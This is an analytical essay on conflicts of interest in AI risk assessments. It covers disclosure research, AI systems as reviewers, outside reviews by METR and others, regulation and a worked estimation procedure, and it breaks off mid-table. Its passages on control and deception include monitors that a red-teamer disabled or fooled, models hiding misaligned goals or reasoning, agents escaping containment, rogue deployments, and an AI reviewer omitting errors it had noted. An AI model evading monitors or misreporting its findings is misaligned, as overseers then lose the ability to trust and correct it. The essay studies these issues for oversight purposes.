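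Disclosure does help when people can avoid a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers helped people guess the number of filled dots in a grid. When advisers couldn't avoid being paid for high guesses, disclosure increased their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. When they could choose to be paid for accuracy instead, 63% accepted the conflict if it would stay secret and 33% if they had to reveal it. With that choice, disclosure reduced average exaggeration from 62 dots to 8. Most advisers who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons.

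A disclosure rule is most useful before anyone appoints a reviewer. A reviewer who would have to declare shares in an AI developer may sell them or turn down the job. The rule helps less with a conflict that nobody can remove, such as a developer's interest in its own product.

Competition between advisers can replace compulsory disclosure only if clients want the truth. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, argue that such disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But the Gujarat auditors also competed for clients, and those clients were plants with good reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

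### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems can now review a long report in minutes, and some find most of the errors researchers plant. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included wrong numbers, faulty mathematics, misreported citations and contradictions. They tested three models with two different prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and 978 lines of detailed instructions.

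| Share of errors found | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |

Skepthical, a system the same researchers built from several companies' models, found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. It did especially well on astrophysics citations because it had to fetch and read the cited papers. A coding agent could also have fetched them but never did. Two small reviewing systems found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

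These differences let an author choose a lenient reviewer. A developer or campaign group could pick a weak model, give it a vague instruction and truthfully announce that an AI review had found few problems. To prevent this, someone other than the author should choose the model and the instructions, and publish both along with every review.

Other studies found much lower detection rates. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two openly available models, which caught 12% of planted errors, or 22% when told to verify what they read. The models also scored papers more generously than human reviewers did, including papers the conference had rejected. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) caught 27% of errors planted in papers' findings, results or conclusions. It sometimes recorded an error in its working notes but left it out of the review, so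 readers should ask for the notes as well. *FLAWS* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 did better when asked to look for errors than when asked for a general review.

The *BMJ* reviewers' 29% isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 81%, because the *BMJ* errors concerned how researchers had designed and run a study, while Zubeldia and colleagues tested only errors that someone can point to in the text. They didn't test whether AI reviewers notice a missing control or a doubtful interpretation, and a risk assessment can be biased without containing any error of the kind they planted. Most of the systems raised few false alarms overall, but the stronger systems' mathematical objections were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% of the time in machine learning. An author could use those error rates as an excuse to dismiss a correct objection.

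AI reviewers may also favour their own work. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that language models recognise and prefer text they have written. The bias may be shrinking. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether its models scored transcripts higher when they were labelled as Claude's. The effect was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, but larger for some other Claude models. A model could pass this test and still share its developer's assumptions about what counts as safe.

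Developers have begun to use their own models as reviewers. One of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". Such a review can be critical. Mythos, reviewing the alignment report for Claude Opus 4.7, commented that the evaluation had been done under time pressure. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, decides what it sees and can replace it, so the arrangement fails most of the tests of independence. Its main advantage is that the company can show its own model confidential material without sending it to anyone else.

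*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that most of that model's evaluators came from its own model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If any model had a hidden tendency to deceive, an evaluator from the same family might have it too, and its approval would be very weak evidence that the model is honest.

A developer could reduce the problem by adding reviewers built on rival companies' models. If it can't share confidential material with those companies, it could run a rival's downloadable model on its own computers and let an outsider choose its instructions. Rivals' models may share many of the same blind spots, so the outsider should also plant some errors that favour the developer's conclusion and some that count against it. Any reviewer, including one built on a rival's model, is biased if it catches one kind much more often than the other.

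## Outside reviews of AI risk assessments

Published reviews of AI risk assessments are rare, but a few reviewers have described their conclusions and the terms they worked under. Some reviewed a report by Carlsmith, who was worried about AI risk. Others reviewed reports in which Anthropic argued that its own models posed little risk.

### Twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report

In 2021 Open Philanthropy, which then employed Carlsmith, began collecting reviews of a draft of the report on power-seeking AI. It eventually published twelve, along with some replies from Carlsmith. An academic economist also reviewed the draft but declined to make the review public.

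| Reviewer | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | One of the reviewer's main points |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | over 77% | People would respond badly even to clear warnings |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Powerful AI may come soon, with few useful warnings |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | The report should look at what has to go right |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Safe AI systems might keep dangerous ones in check |
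| Neel Nanda | 9% | Developers are less rational than the report assumes |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | People may well avoid the first large failures |
| David Wallace | 2% | Powerful AI will probably take longer |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Early failures would prompt corrections |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Competition and other AI systems make correction fairly easy |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Developers may find it easy to select AI that doesn't seek power |
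| Anonymous computer scientist | below 0.001% | The report neglects deliberate misuse by people |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | A permanent loss of human power is very unlikely |

The median of the reviewers' estimates is a little under 3% and the mean is about 17%, so Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Neither average shows what informed people in general believe, because of how Open Philanthropy found the reviewers. It approached several of them because it expected them to disagree with the report, some in each direction, which is a good way to find objections. Others came through a note to Oxford's Global Priorities Institute or by less systematic routes. When a reader asked why there were so few mainstream machine learning researchers, the organisers replied that those researchers' reactions hadn't been their priority.

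On the form that Aschenbrenner (2021) completed, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to send their answers to a staff member, who would normally pass them to Carlsmith, the report's author. Reviewers could also send the staff member private comments. This made it easier to be blunt about a colleague's work, but it meant that Carlsmith's employer might hold criticism nobody else could see.

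The result of giving every premise a probability surprised at least one reviewer. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel writes that the 0.4% estimate came from multiplying those probabilities, and that a direct guess would have been closer to a couple of percent. Garfinkel thought the number of steps might have lowered the result, and Carlsmith was sympathetic to that possibility.

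Ten of the twelve reviews came in before Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. The median of those ten was 2%, so Carlsmith moved away from the typical reviewer. That isn't necessarily a sign of bias, since an author should respond to good arguments rather than to the number of reviewers who hold a view, especially when the reviewers were chosen for their disagreement. But Carlsmith didn't publish how much each review had affected each premise, so readers can't check whether objections from worried reviewers counted for more than objections from sceptical ones.

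### The superforecasters' review

Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have 21 superforecasters review the same report. Their median answers, from 2023, differ from Carlsmith's in an unexpected way:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant kind of AI becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
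| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Overall estimate** | **5%** | **1%** |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises gives 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Multiplying their probabilities for the last three gives 0.5%, about a fiftieth of Carlsmith's 25%. So the superforecasters accepted that people would probably want to build hard-to-control AI but thought people would almost certainly stop it from taking over, which the overall estimates alone don't show.

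Multiplying all six of the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. The product of a group's medians can differ from its overall median even if every member is consistent, so the gap doesn't prove a mistake. But an author could quote either figure as the superforecasters' view. An author could also choose a third figure, their 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence by 2200 if such AI arrived by 2070.

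Carlsmith moved somewhat towards the superforecasters' view and gave three reasons for not moving further. Their written arguments weren't very persuasive, their record on long-term questions was less proven, and the original estimate already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried. The results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament support the second reason, since they show no link between short-run accuracy and any particular view of the long run. The third relies on an allowance of unknown size. If Carlsmith had written down beforehand how far a superforecaster median of 1% or of 20% would move the estimate, readers could have told whether the response was even-handed.

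### METR's first two reviews of Anthropic

METR is a research charity that tests what AI models can do and whether they might act against their developers' wishes. It published three reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and May 2026 and agreed with the main conclusion each time.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models |
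| Anthropic's rating | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible | Very low |
| METR's view of the rating | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but because of outside evidence |
| METR's view of the reasoning | Mostly adequate, sometimes overconfident | Significant problems | Inadequate to support the rating |
| Changes Anthropic required to the review | None | One minor point reworded | None |

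The first review took about two months. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team read the full report and an internal critique of it, then questioned Anthropic's staff in writing and on calls. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had shared everything important about the model's abilities. To check the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It managed to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

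METR asked whether Anthropic's training put pressure on the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone reading that reasoning. Anthropic first said the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's questions led to the revision, but METR still depended on Anthropic to investigate itself and report what it found.

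METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the model could hide misaligned goals without writing anything suspicious. METR thought Anthropic had been too confident that its tests would reveal such goals. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had revised its report. The review's main benefit may therefore have been that it improved the report.

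In March 2026, METR handled revisions more openly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February 11 version, and a separate review covers the March 3 version. The revisions removed two significant problems and six minor ones. METR recommends reading the review of the earlier version, which shows what Anthropic wrote before outsiders objected.

METR's two main objections this time were that the model might have recognised some of the tests as tests, and that Anthropic had given little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR also said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. The evidence about the model's upper limit came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR examined more closely in its next review.

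### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on the danger that AI could take over research and make whole technical fields advance too fast. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace even the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They judged whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

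Eleven of the 16 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic sent direct messages to the last five to clarify what they had meant. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

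Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted them as a no. METR considered the summary inaccurate. In fact, fifteen people thought the model had less than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold, four of them only after a follow-up, and one hadn't given a direct answer.

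Following up with only one side can skew a survey even when nobody applies pressure. Suppose one in five employees would change their answer after a conversation about it, whichever answer they gave first. Talking to only the five who gave alarming answers would leave four alarming answers on average. Talking to all sixteen employees would also turn about two of the eleven reassuring answers into alarming ones, for a total of about six. Anthropic may well have been right that some of the five had misread the question, but some of the eleven could have misread it too. Ferman and Finamor looked for the same selective checking among applicants for research jobs. METR rated the follow-up a minor problem. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

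METR rated the survey's answer options a significant problem. The lowest probability on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have ticked the same box. Even if all 16 employees had ticked it straight away, the survey couldn't have shown that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

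The survey's wording also pointed towards a reassuring answer. Its title referred to ASL-4, the stricter level of safeguards that a yes might trigger, and its opening line called the survey one of the main inputs on ruling that level "out or in". The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR called the wording a minor problem and recommended neutral language. It also wanted a larger sample and a description of how long each participant had used the model.

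METR also doubted that employees can judge how much AI affects their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. This is a good reason to distrust such surveys, but if Anthropic's staff overrated AI as those programmers did, the survey would have exaggerated the model's abilities rather than hidden them.

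METR also found two gaps in the argument that were unrelated to the survey. First, Anthropic expected AI to automate AI research before any other dangerous field, so it treated AI research as an early warning for the rest. METR thought this was probably right but that Anthropic should have argued for it. Second, Anthropic considered only whether AI could take over research completely. Progress could become dangerously fast long before then if AI systems ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction, so METR was unsure whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

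### Accepting the conclusion without the argument

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the rating because its own tests suggested the model wasn't capable enough, and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating an important field of research. Some unpublished material from Anthropic also suggested a lower risk, but METR didn't think this material was enough without the outside evidence.

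Giving separate verdicts on the argument and the conclusion was good practice. A reviewer who gives only an overall verdict has to either approve a bad argument or reject a conclusion that is probably true. But most of the reassuring evidence came from months of public use, so Anthropic couldn't have relied on it when it released the model. Such evidence won't exist for a model a developer keeps to itself, like the "Model 2" Anthropic disclosed in August. The argument in the report matters most for those models, because reviewers will have little else to rely on.

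METR again wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood on April 27 and one that assumed changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic was to clarify that one employee had never directly answered the survey, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements the survey asked about, because omitting it slightly overstated the result. These changes would correct the description of the survey but not its design, and METR kept its other objections in the second version. METR (2026) again recommends the first version to readers.

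### How independent METR was

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked each review before publication. For the 2026 reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which it didn't use. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared. That gives a developer more reason not to use a veto than if it had commissioned the review in secret. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive information but not block a whole review.

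A veto can affect a review even if no one uses it, because a reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid provoking one. The published texts don't suggest that this happened on a large scale. In May, for example, METR told readers that Anthropic had miscounted its own survey, an embarrassing finding.

METR's reliance on Anthropic's good faith is a bigger weakness. In its March review, METR dropped or downgraded several objections after private explanations that readers can't examine. It also repeated Anthropic's claim about the survey that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones. METR learned that this was wrong only in later correspondence. A reviewer with direct access to the survey responses and messages could have found the mistake at the time.

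METR has commitments too. Its work matters more if AI is dangerous, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work on AI safety at OpenAI. These commitments should make METR quicker to find fault with a low risk rating, so its agreement with one carries more weight than an AI-risk sceptic's would. But METR also needs access to developers' models, which gives it a reason to be lenient. It depends on donors, whom it thanks in its *Progress Report* (2026). It says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

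METR's May review criticised the reasoning but accepted the rating. A reviewer that wanted to keep both its reputation and its access might have written much the same. The best evidence against that motive would be a review in which METR rejected a developer's rating. METR has agreed with all three ratings it has reviewed so far, so it hasn't had to decide whether to publish a rejection.

### Reports since May 2026

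Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, was 186 pages long. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could by then demand an outside review but hadn't asked for one. The report did include a review by Claude, which Zvi says questioned one of the company's reassurances about its alignment tests.

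The August report also shows the limits of reviewing only part of an assessment. Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its filters against misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it retroactively raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes. METR hadn't reviewed the sections on those weapons in the February report. Even if it had, reading the argument probably wouldn't have revealed the gap. Someone would have had to check whether the filters were running, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution readings.

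Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires an outside review whenever the Trust asks for one, though that review can be private. Otherwise, Anthropic has to commission one only when a report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and its redactions must leave readers unable to judge the conclusions for themselves. When both apply, the terms are better than METR's were:

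- The Trust must approve the reviewers.
- Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those individuals may not have close personal relationships with its staff.
- Reviewers see nearly everything, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.
- They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

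The condition about redactions is a poor one because a company can avoid redactions by leaving things out. The most serious problems METR found were in a section where Anthropic hadn't asked it to assess any redactions. That section relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had never included in the report. Readers can't examine that evidence any more than they can examine redacted text, but it might not count as redacted.

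It is also unclear whether Anthropic's November announcement that it had crossed the threshold satisfies the first condition, because the company didn't base it on any current model. The next report is due by February 2027. If it is published without an outside review, Anthropic may have complied with the wording of its policy, but readers will have lost that check when the company itself describes the danger as most serious.

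### Four developers at once

METR has also written its own risk assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

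The companies had less control over this report than Anthropic had over the reviews. They could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. METR also did more of its own checking. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which stood in for a model's written reasoning.

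METR also benefited from choosing its own question in the four-company report. In its reviews of Anthropic, it mostly had to follow the company's list of threats and line of argument. An author who leaves out a danger may then get a favourable review of everything else. The four-company report also covered a period of time instead of a single model at its release, so it could include systems that the public never sees.

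Other outside work is narrower. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and in 2025 it reviewed how OpenAI had checked whether someone could retrain its downloadable gpt-oss models for dangerous uses. Testing a model gives a developer better evidence, but the developer still decides what it means for the overall risk. GovAI thinks even Anthropic's risk reports rely largely on self-reporting, and hopes other companies will start publishing such reports.

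### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any serious risks, but it doesn't itself require outside evaluators. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, generally does. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

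Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test each model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and its powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026.

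California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may deter lies but not weak arguments that their authors sincerely believe. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also centres on published safety plans and incident reports.

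California nearly went further with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 to check whether they were complying with the law, including by following their own safety plans. In its current policy, Anthropic promises a similar outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. Such audits can catch broken promises, but a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still base its conclusion on a survey that can't support it.

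### Proposals for stronger audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage (who used to work on policy at OpenAI) and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. They range from audits that depend heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits with enough access to detect deliberate deception. Labeling reviews this way would help readers see how much the reviewer took on trust, which they currently have to search a review's appendix to learn. METR's reviews of Anthropic would rank near the bottom, and the weeks a METR researcher spent inside the company would rank considerably higher.

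Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough, probably under national regulation. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do this voluntarily until then. At present, Anthropic's chief executive and the official in charge of its policy decide whether its risk assessment is adequate.

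Even with more access and authority, auditors would still need someone to choose and pay them. If developers do this, annual audits could recreate Gujarat's old market in lenient auditors. A regulator could instead charge every large developer a fee and assign reviewers from an approved pool. The pool would have to include both people who doubt the catastrophic scenarios and people who fear them. Few organisations now have the skills to do this work, so the first pools would be small, and many reviewers would know the people who wrote the assessments.

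## A worked procedure for committed authors

Outside review still leaves people with a stake in the answer to write the assessment. A stricter remedy would bar them from writing one at all. The case for a bar has four premises:

1. Prior commitments shift judgments by enough to matter.
2. Authors can't correct the shift themselves, and readers can't correct it for them.
3. People without a commitment could do the work about as well.
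4. A bar would remove committed authors from both sides about equally.

There is good evidence from outside AI, such as Murrie's experiment with forensic experts, that commitments shift judgments. These shifts are also hard to correct, because experts rarely notice their own bias and disclosing a conflict of interest can make readers' estimates worse. The case for barring committed authors is much weaker when it comes to expertise and balance.

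Expertise and concern tend to go together. Someone who decides early that AI poses little danger will usually study something else, so most people who have spent ten years studying AI risk think it is serious. Developers' employees know things that outsiders don't, and they have salaries and shares at stake. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did. An assessment that excluded these people would lose some of their knowledge.

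A bar on advocates would also fall unevenly, because in practice it would probably exclude only campaigners. Campaigners sign open letters, while an academic who has written three papers calling the danger overblown looks like an ordinary scholar. Developers can't be excluded because they hold much of the evidence. Suppose 30 experts are available, and ten put the risk at 20%, ten at 2% and ten at 0.1%. Their average is 7.4%. If eight of the most worried and one of the least worried have signed public statements, excluding everyone who signed lowers the average to 2.9%, although nobody has changed their mind.

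Opposed advocates can help an inquiry. In 2011 the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments. People are lenient towards their own arguments and demanding of their opponents', so bias does less harm when the two sides argue with each other. Some of the better evidence for this comes from a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, in which 9% of students working alone solved a hard logic puzzle, compared with 75% of groups. But people can recognise the answer to a logic puzzle once someone explains it, which they can't do with a forecast for 2040. In the 2023 collaboration, eight weeks of argument barely brought the two sides closer.

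The philosopher Philip Kitcher made a related argument in 1990 about how scientists should divide their labour. Suppose ten researchers have a 60% chance of solving a problem if they all use the most promising method. If only seven use it, their chance falls to 55%, but the other three have a 20% chance with a rival method. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 64%. A stubborn minority can therefore help everyone, even if its members are too confident. Kitcher's argument is about which ideas to pursue, not which to believe. It supports letting committed authors search for evidence, argue and draft, as long as neither side controls the final estimate.

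### How official assessments handle committed authors

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has publicly called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The rules for the report's first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the chair the final say on the scope, the writers and the wording. They limited that power by having governments nominate the expert panel that advised the chair, and by letting panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The report could not make policy recommendations.

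The writing team had joint discretion over the content of the 2026 edition, though the chair kept ultimate responsibility. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists commented on early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups reviewed a combined draft. These arrangements stop a chair from hearing only from people who agree with them and from using the report to argue for a ban. But the 2024 rules didn't require anyone to publish the reviewers' comments or explain why the writers had rejected them, so outsiders can't tell whether one side's objections were rejected more often. The report's language is milder than Bengio's own, which is the best sign that the arrangements work, but this is weak evidence because nobody knows what Bengio would have written without them.

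Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and told reporters that making policy recommendations would "pollute" the panel's ability to provide evidence, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). The co-chairs then released their own message alongside the panel's report. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes its warning that competition is "leading the world into risks whose magnitude is grossly underestimated". A separate, signed document is a better place for such a view than the assessment itself, where it could be slipped in, but readers who see both on the same day may attribute the message to all 40 members.

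The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) presents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that this hides disagreements the panel was supposed to document. They also object that the panel published no declarations of its members' interests and relied heavily on developers' evidence after warning about developers who assess themselves. They stress that none of this shows that anyone has captured the panel. Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

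The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, has stricter rules. Its procedures (IPCC, 2013) call for authors with a range of views. Experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Review editors, who may not be authors or reviewers of the same material, help ensure that each chapter is balanced. The IPCC then publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

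*Peer Review* (2022), by one of the scientists who wrote the IPCC's sixth assessment, reports that reviewers sent 199,630 comments on the assessment and that the first outside review "dramatically improved the draft". Even reviewers with no scientific affiliation sometimes found significant errors. But the authors struggled to keep up with the comments, and only one of the three review editors for one chapter was exceptionally diligent. Authors also found ways to deflect objections to how they had framed an issue. When reviewers objected to a 2018 report's optimism about burning plants for energy and burying the carbon, some authors replied that the IPCC couldn't be "policy prescriptive", using a rule meant to keep politics out as an excuse to ignore the criticism.

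*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) suggests that authors write down their assessments before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. It also suggests giving the chance of surviving as well as the chance of dying, since people react differently to the two. On its scale for expressing uncertainty, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and authors report their confidence in the evidence separately. The scale is too coarse for AI catastrophe. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%, so the sceptics' 0.1% and a figure a thousand times smaller would get the same label.

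Rules that prevent exaggeration can cause understatement. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, call this "erring on the side of least drama" and suggest that scientific norms of restraint and moderation may be a cause. They discuss evidence that IPCC assessments had under-predicted some important features of global warming. One of Brysse's co-authors adds in Scientific American that sea levels had risen faster than two of three earlier IPCC reports forecast. The people making this argument have a position to defend, but Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, an IPCC vice-chair, partly agreed. He conceded that requiring teams of authors to agree on a text makes the process inherently conservative (Climate Central, 2012). An AI assessment should therefore publish the spread of its authors' estimates instead of making them agree on one.

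### A campaign group estimates the risk by 2040

This example follows a hypothetical campaign group that has called for a halt to the development of more capable AI. In January 2027, the group begins estimating the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of 2040. A low estimate would embarrass its staff and disappoint its donors. The group gives itself three months to complete seven steps. The costs of the steps are rough guesses.

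| Step | Bias it addresses | Evidence that it helps | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word the question | Choosing a definition that gives the desired answer | Strong that wording matters, little on the remedy | 3 |
| Commit in advance | Changing the rules after seeing the results | Moderate | 3 |
| Search from both sides | Looking mainly for welcome evidence | Moderate for finding more arguments, weak for accuracy | 40 |
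| Estimate separately | Conforming to colleagues | Moderate | 12 |
| Combine the estimates | Picking the most convenient average | Strong for short-run questions, none for 2040 | 1 |
| Get an outside review | Missing one's own errors and omissions | Strong where someone can repeat a measurement, weak elsewhere | 15 |
| Separate probability from recommendation | Raising a number to support a policy | Almost untested | 4 |

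### The question and the plan

The group first writes the question as "How likely is an AI catastrophe?" A sceptic helps them change it to "What is the probability that, by December 31, 2040, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years?" They agree to count deliberate misuse as well as loss of control, and to ask the question twice, once assuming that development continues under current laws and once assuming that governments enforce a halt from 2028. A single figure would mix up how dangerous AI is with how likely governments are to act, and the group's recommendation depends on the difference between the two.

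The group should word its questions carefully because even asking for odds instead of percentages can greatly change people's answers. A committed author could still agree to a careful question and then put "AI catastrophe" in the headline, so the group promises to print the full question beside every figure it publicises.

Next, the group gives a dated plan to a university librarian, who publishes it. The plan names the panel members and the method for combining their estimates. It commits the group to publish the result whatever it is, and to ask its members to reconsider the call for a halt if the combined estimate is below 0.2%. Registered reports in psychology support their hypotheses far less often than ordinary papers do, but researchers often depart from their plans.

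The easiest way to cheat would be to run the whole exercise in private and register a plan only after seeing the answer. The librarian can't detect this, but the group can make it harder by letting the sceptic name half the panel, since a private run with different people would be a poor guide to the result.

### The search for evidence

Two of the group's researchers and two sceptics each spend ten days collecting evidence. The group pays all four at the same rate. Each pair looks for the best evidence for its own view, then checks the other pair's. The pairs don't have to find equal amounts of evidence. Both pairs write down a likelihood ratio for each item, and they put together items that depend on the same assumption so that nobody counts it twice.

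One item of evidence is the 2026 cases in which AI agents escaped containment during tests. The group's researchers give it a likelihood ratio of 3, because they think such behaviour would be common in a world heading for catastrophe. The sceptics give it 1.2, because they think badly isolated tests would produce it in either world. For someone who starts with a 4% probability of catastrophe, a ratio of 3 raises it to 11%, and 1.2 raises it to just under 5%. The pairs record both ratios instead of averaging them, because the disagreement shows readers what to investigate next.

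The sceptics need to be sincere, because real dissenters were more useful than devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments. Rating evidence item by item didn't improve British analysts' final probabilities, so this step is better for producing a complete file than for producing an accurate probability.

The group could undermine the step by hiring weak or agreeable sceptics. To prevent this, it asks a prominent critic of its work to nominate them. The group could also hide the sceptics' best points in an appendix, so each pair chooses five items that must appear in the main text.

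### The estimates

The panel has 12 members. Four belong to the group or share its views, four are sceptics, and four have good forecasting records and no public position on AI. They all read the same file, and each sends an estimate to the librarian before any discussion, as Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend. After a day of discussion, each member sends a second estimate, and the librarian publishes both sets without names. Anonymity matters most for the group's own staff, who know what answer their employer would like.

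These are the second estimates:

| Panel members | Estimates if development continues | Median | Median with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group and its allies | 8%, 15%, 25%, 40% | 20% | 8% |
| No public position | 0.8%, 2%, 3%, 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
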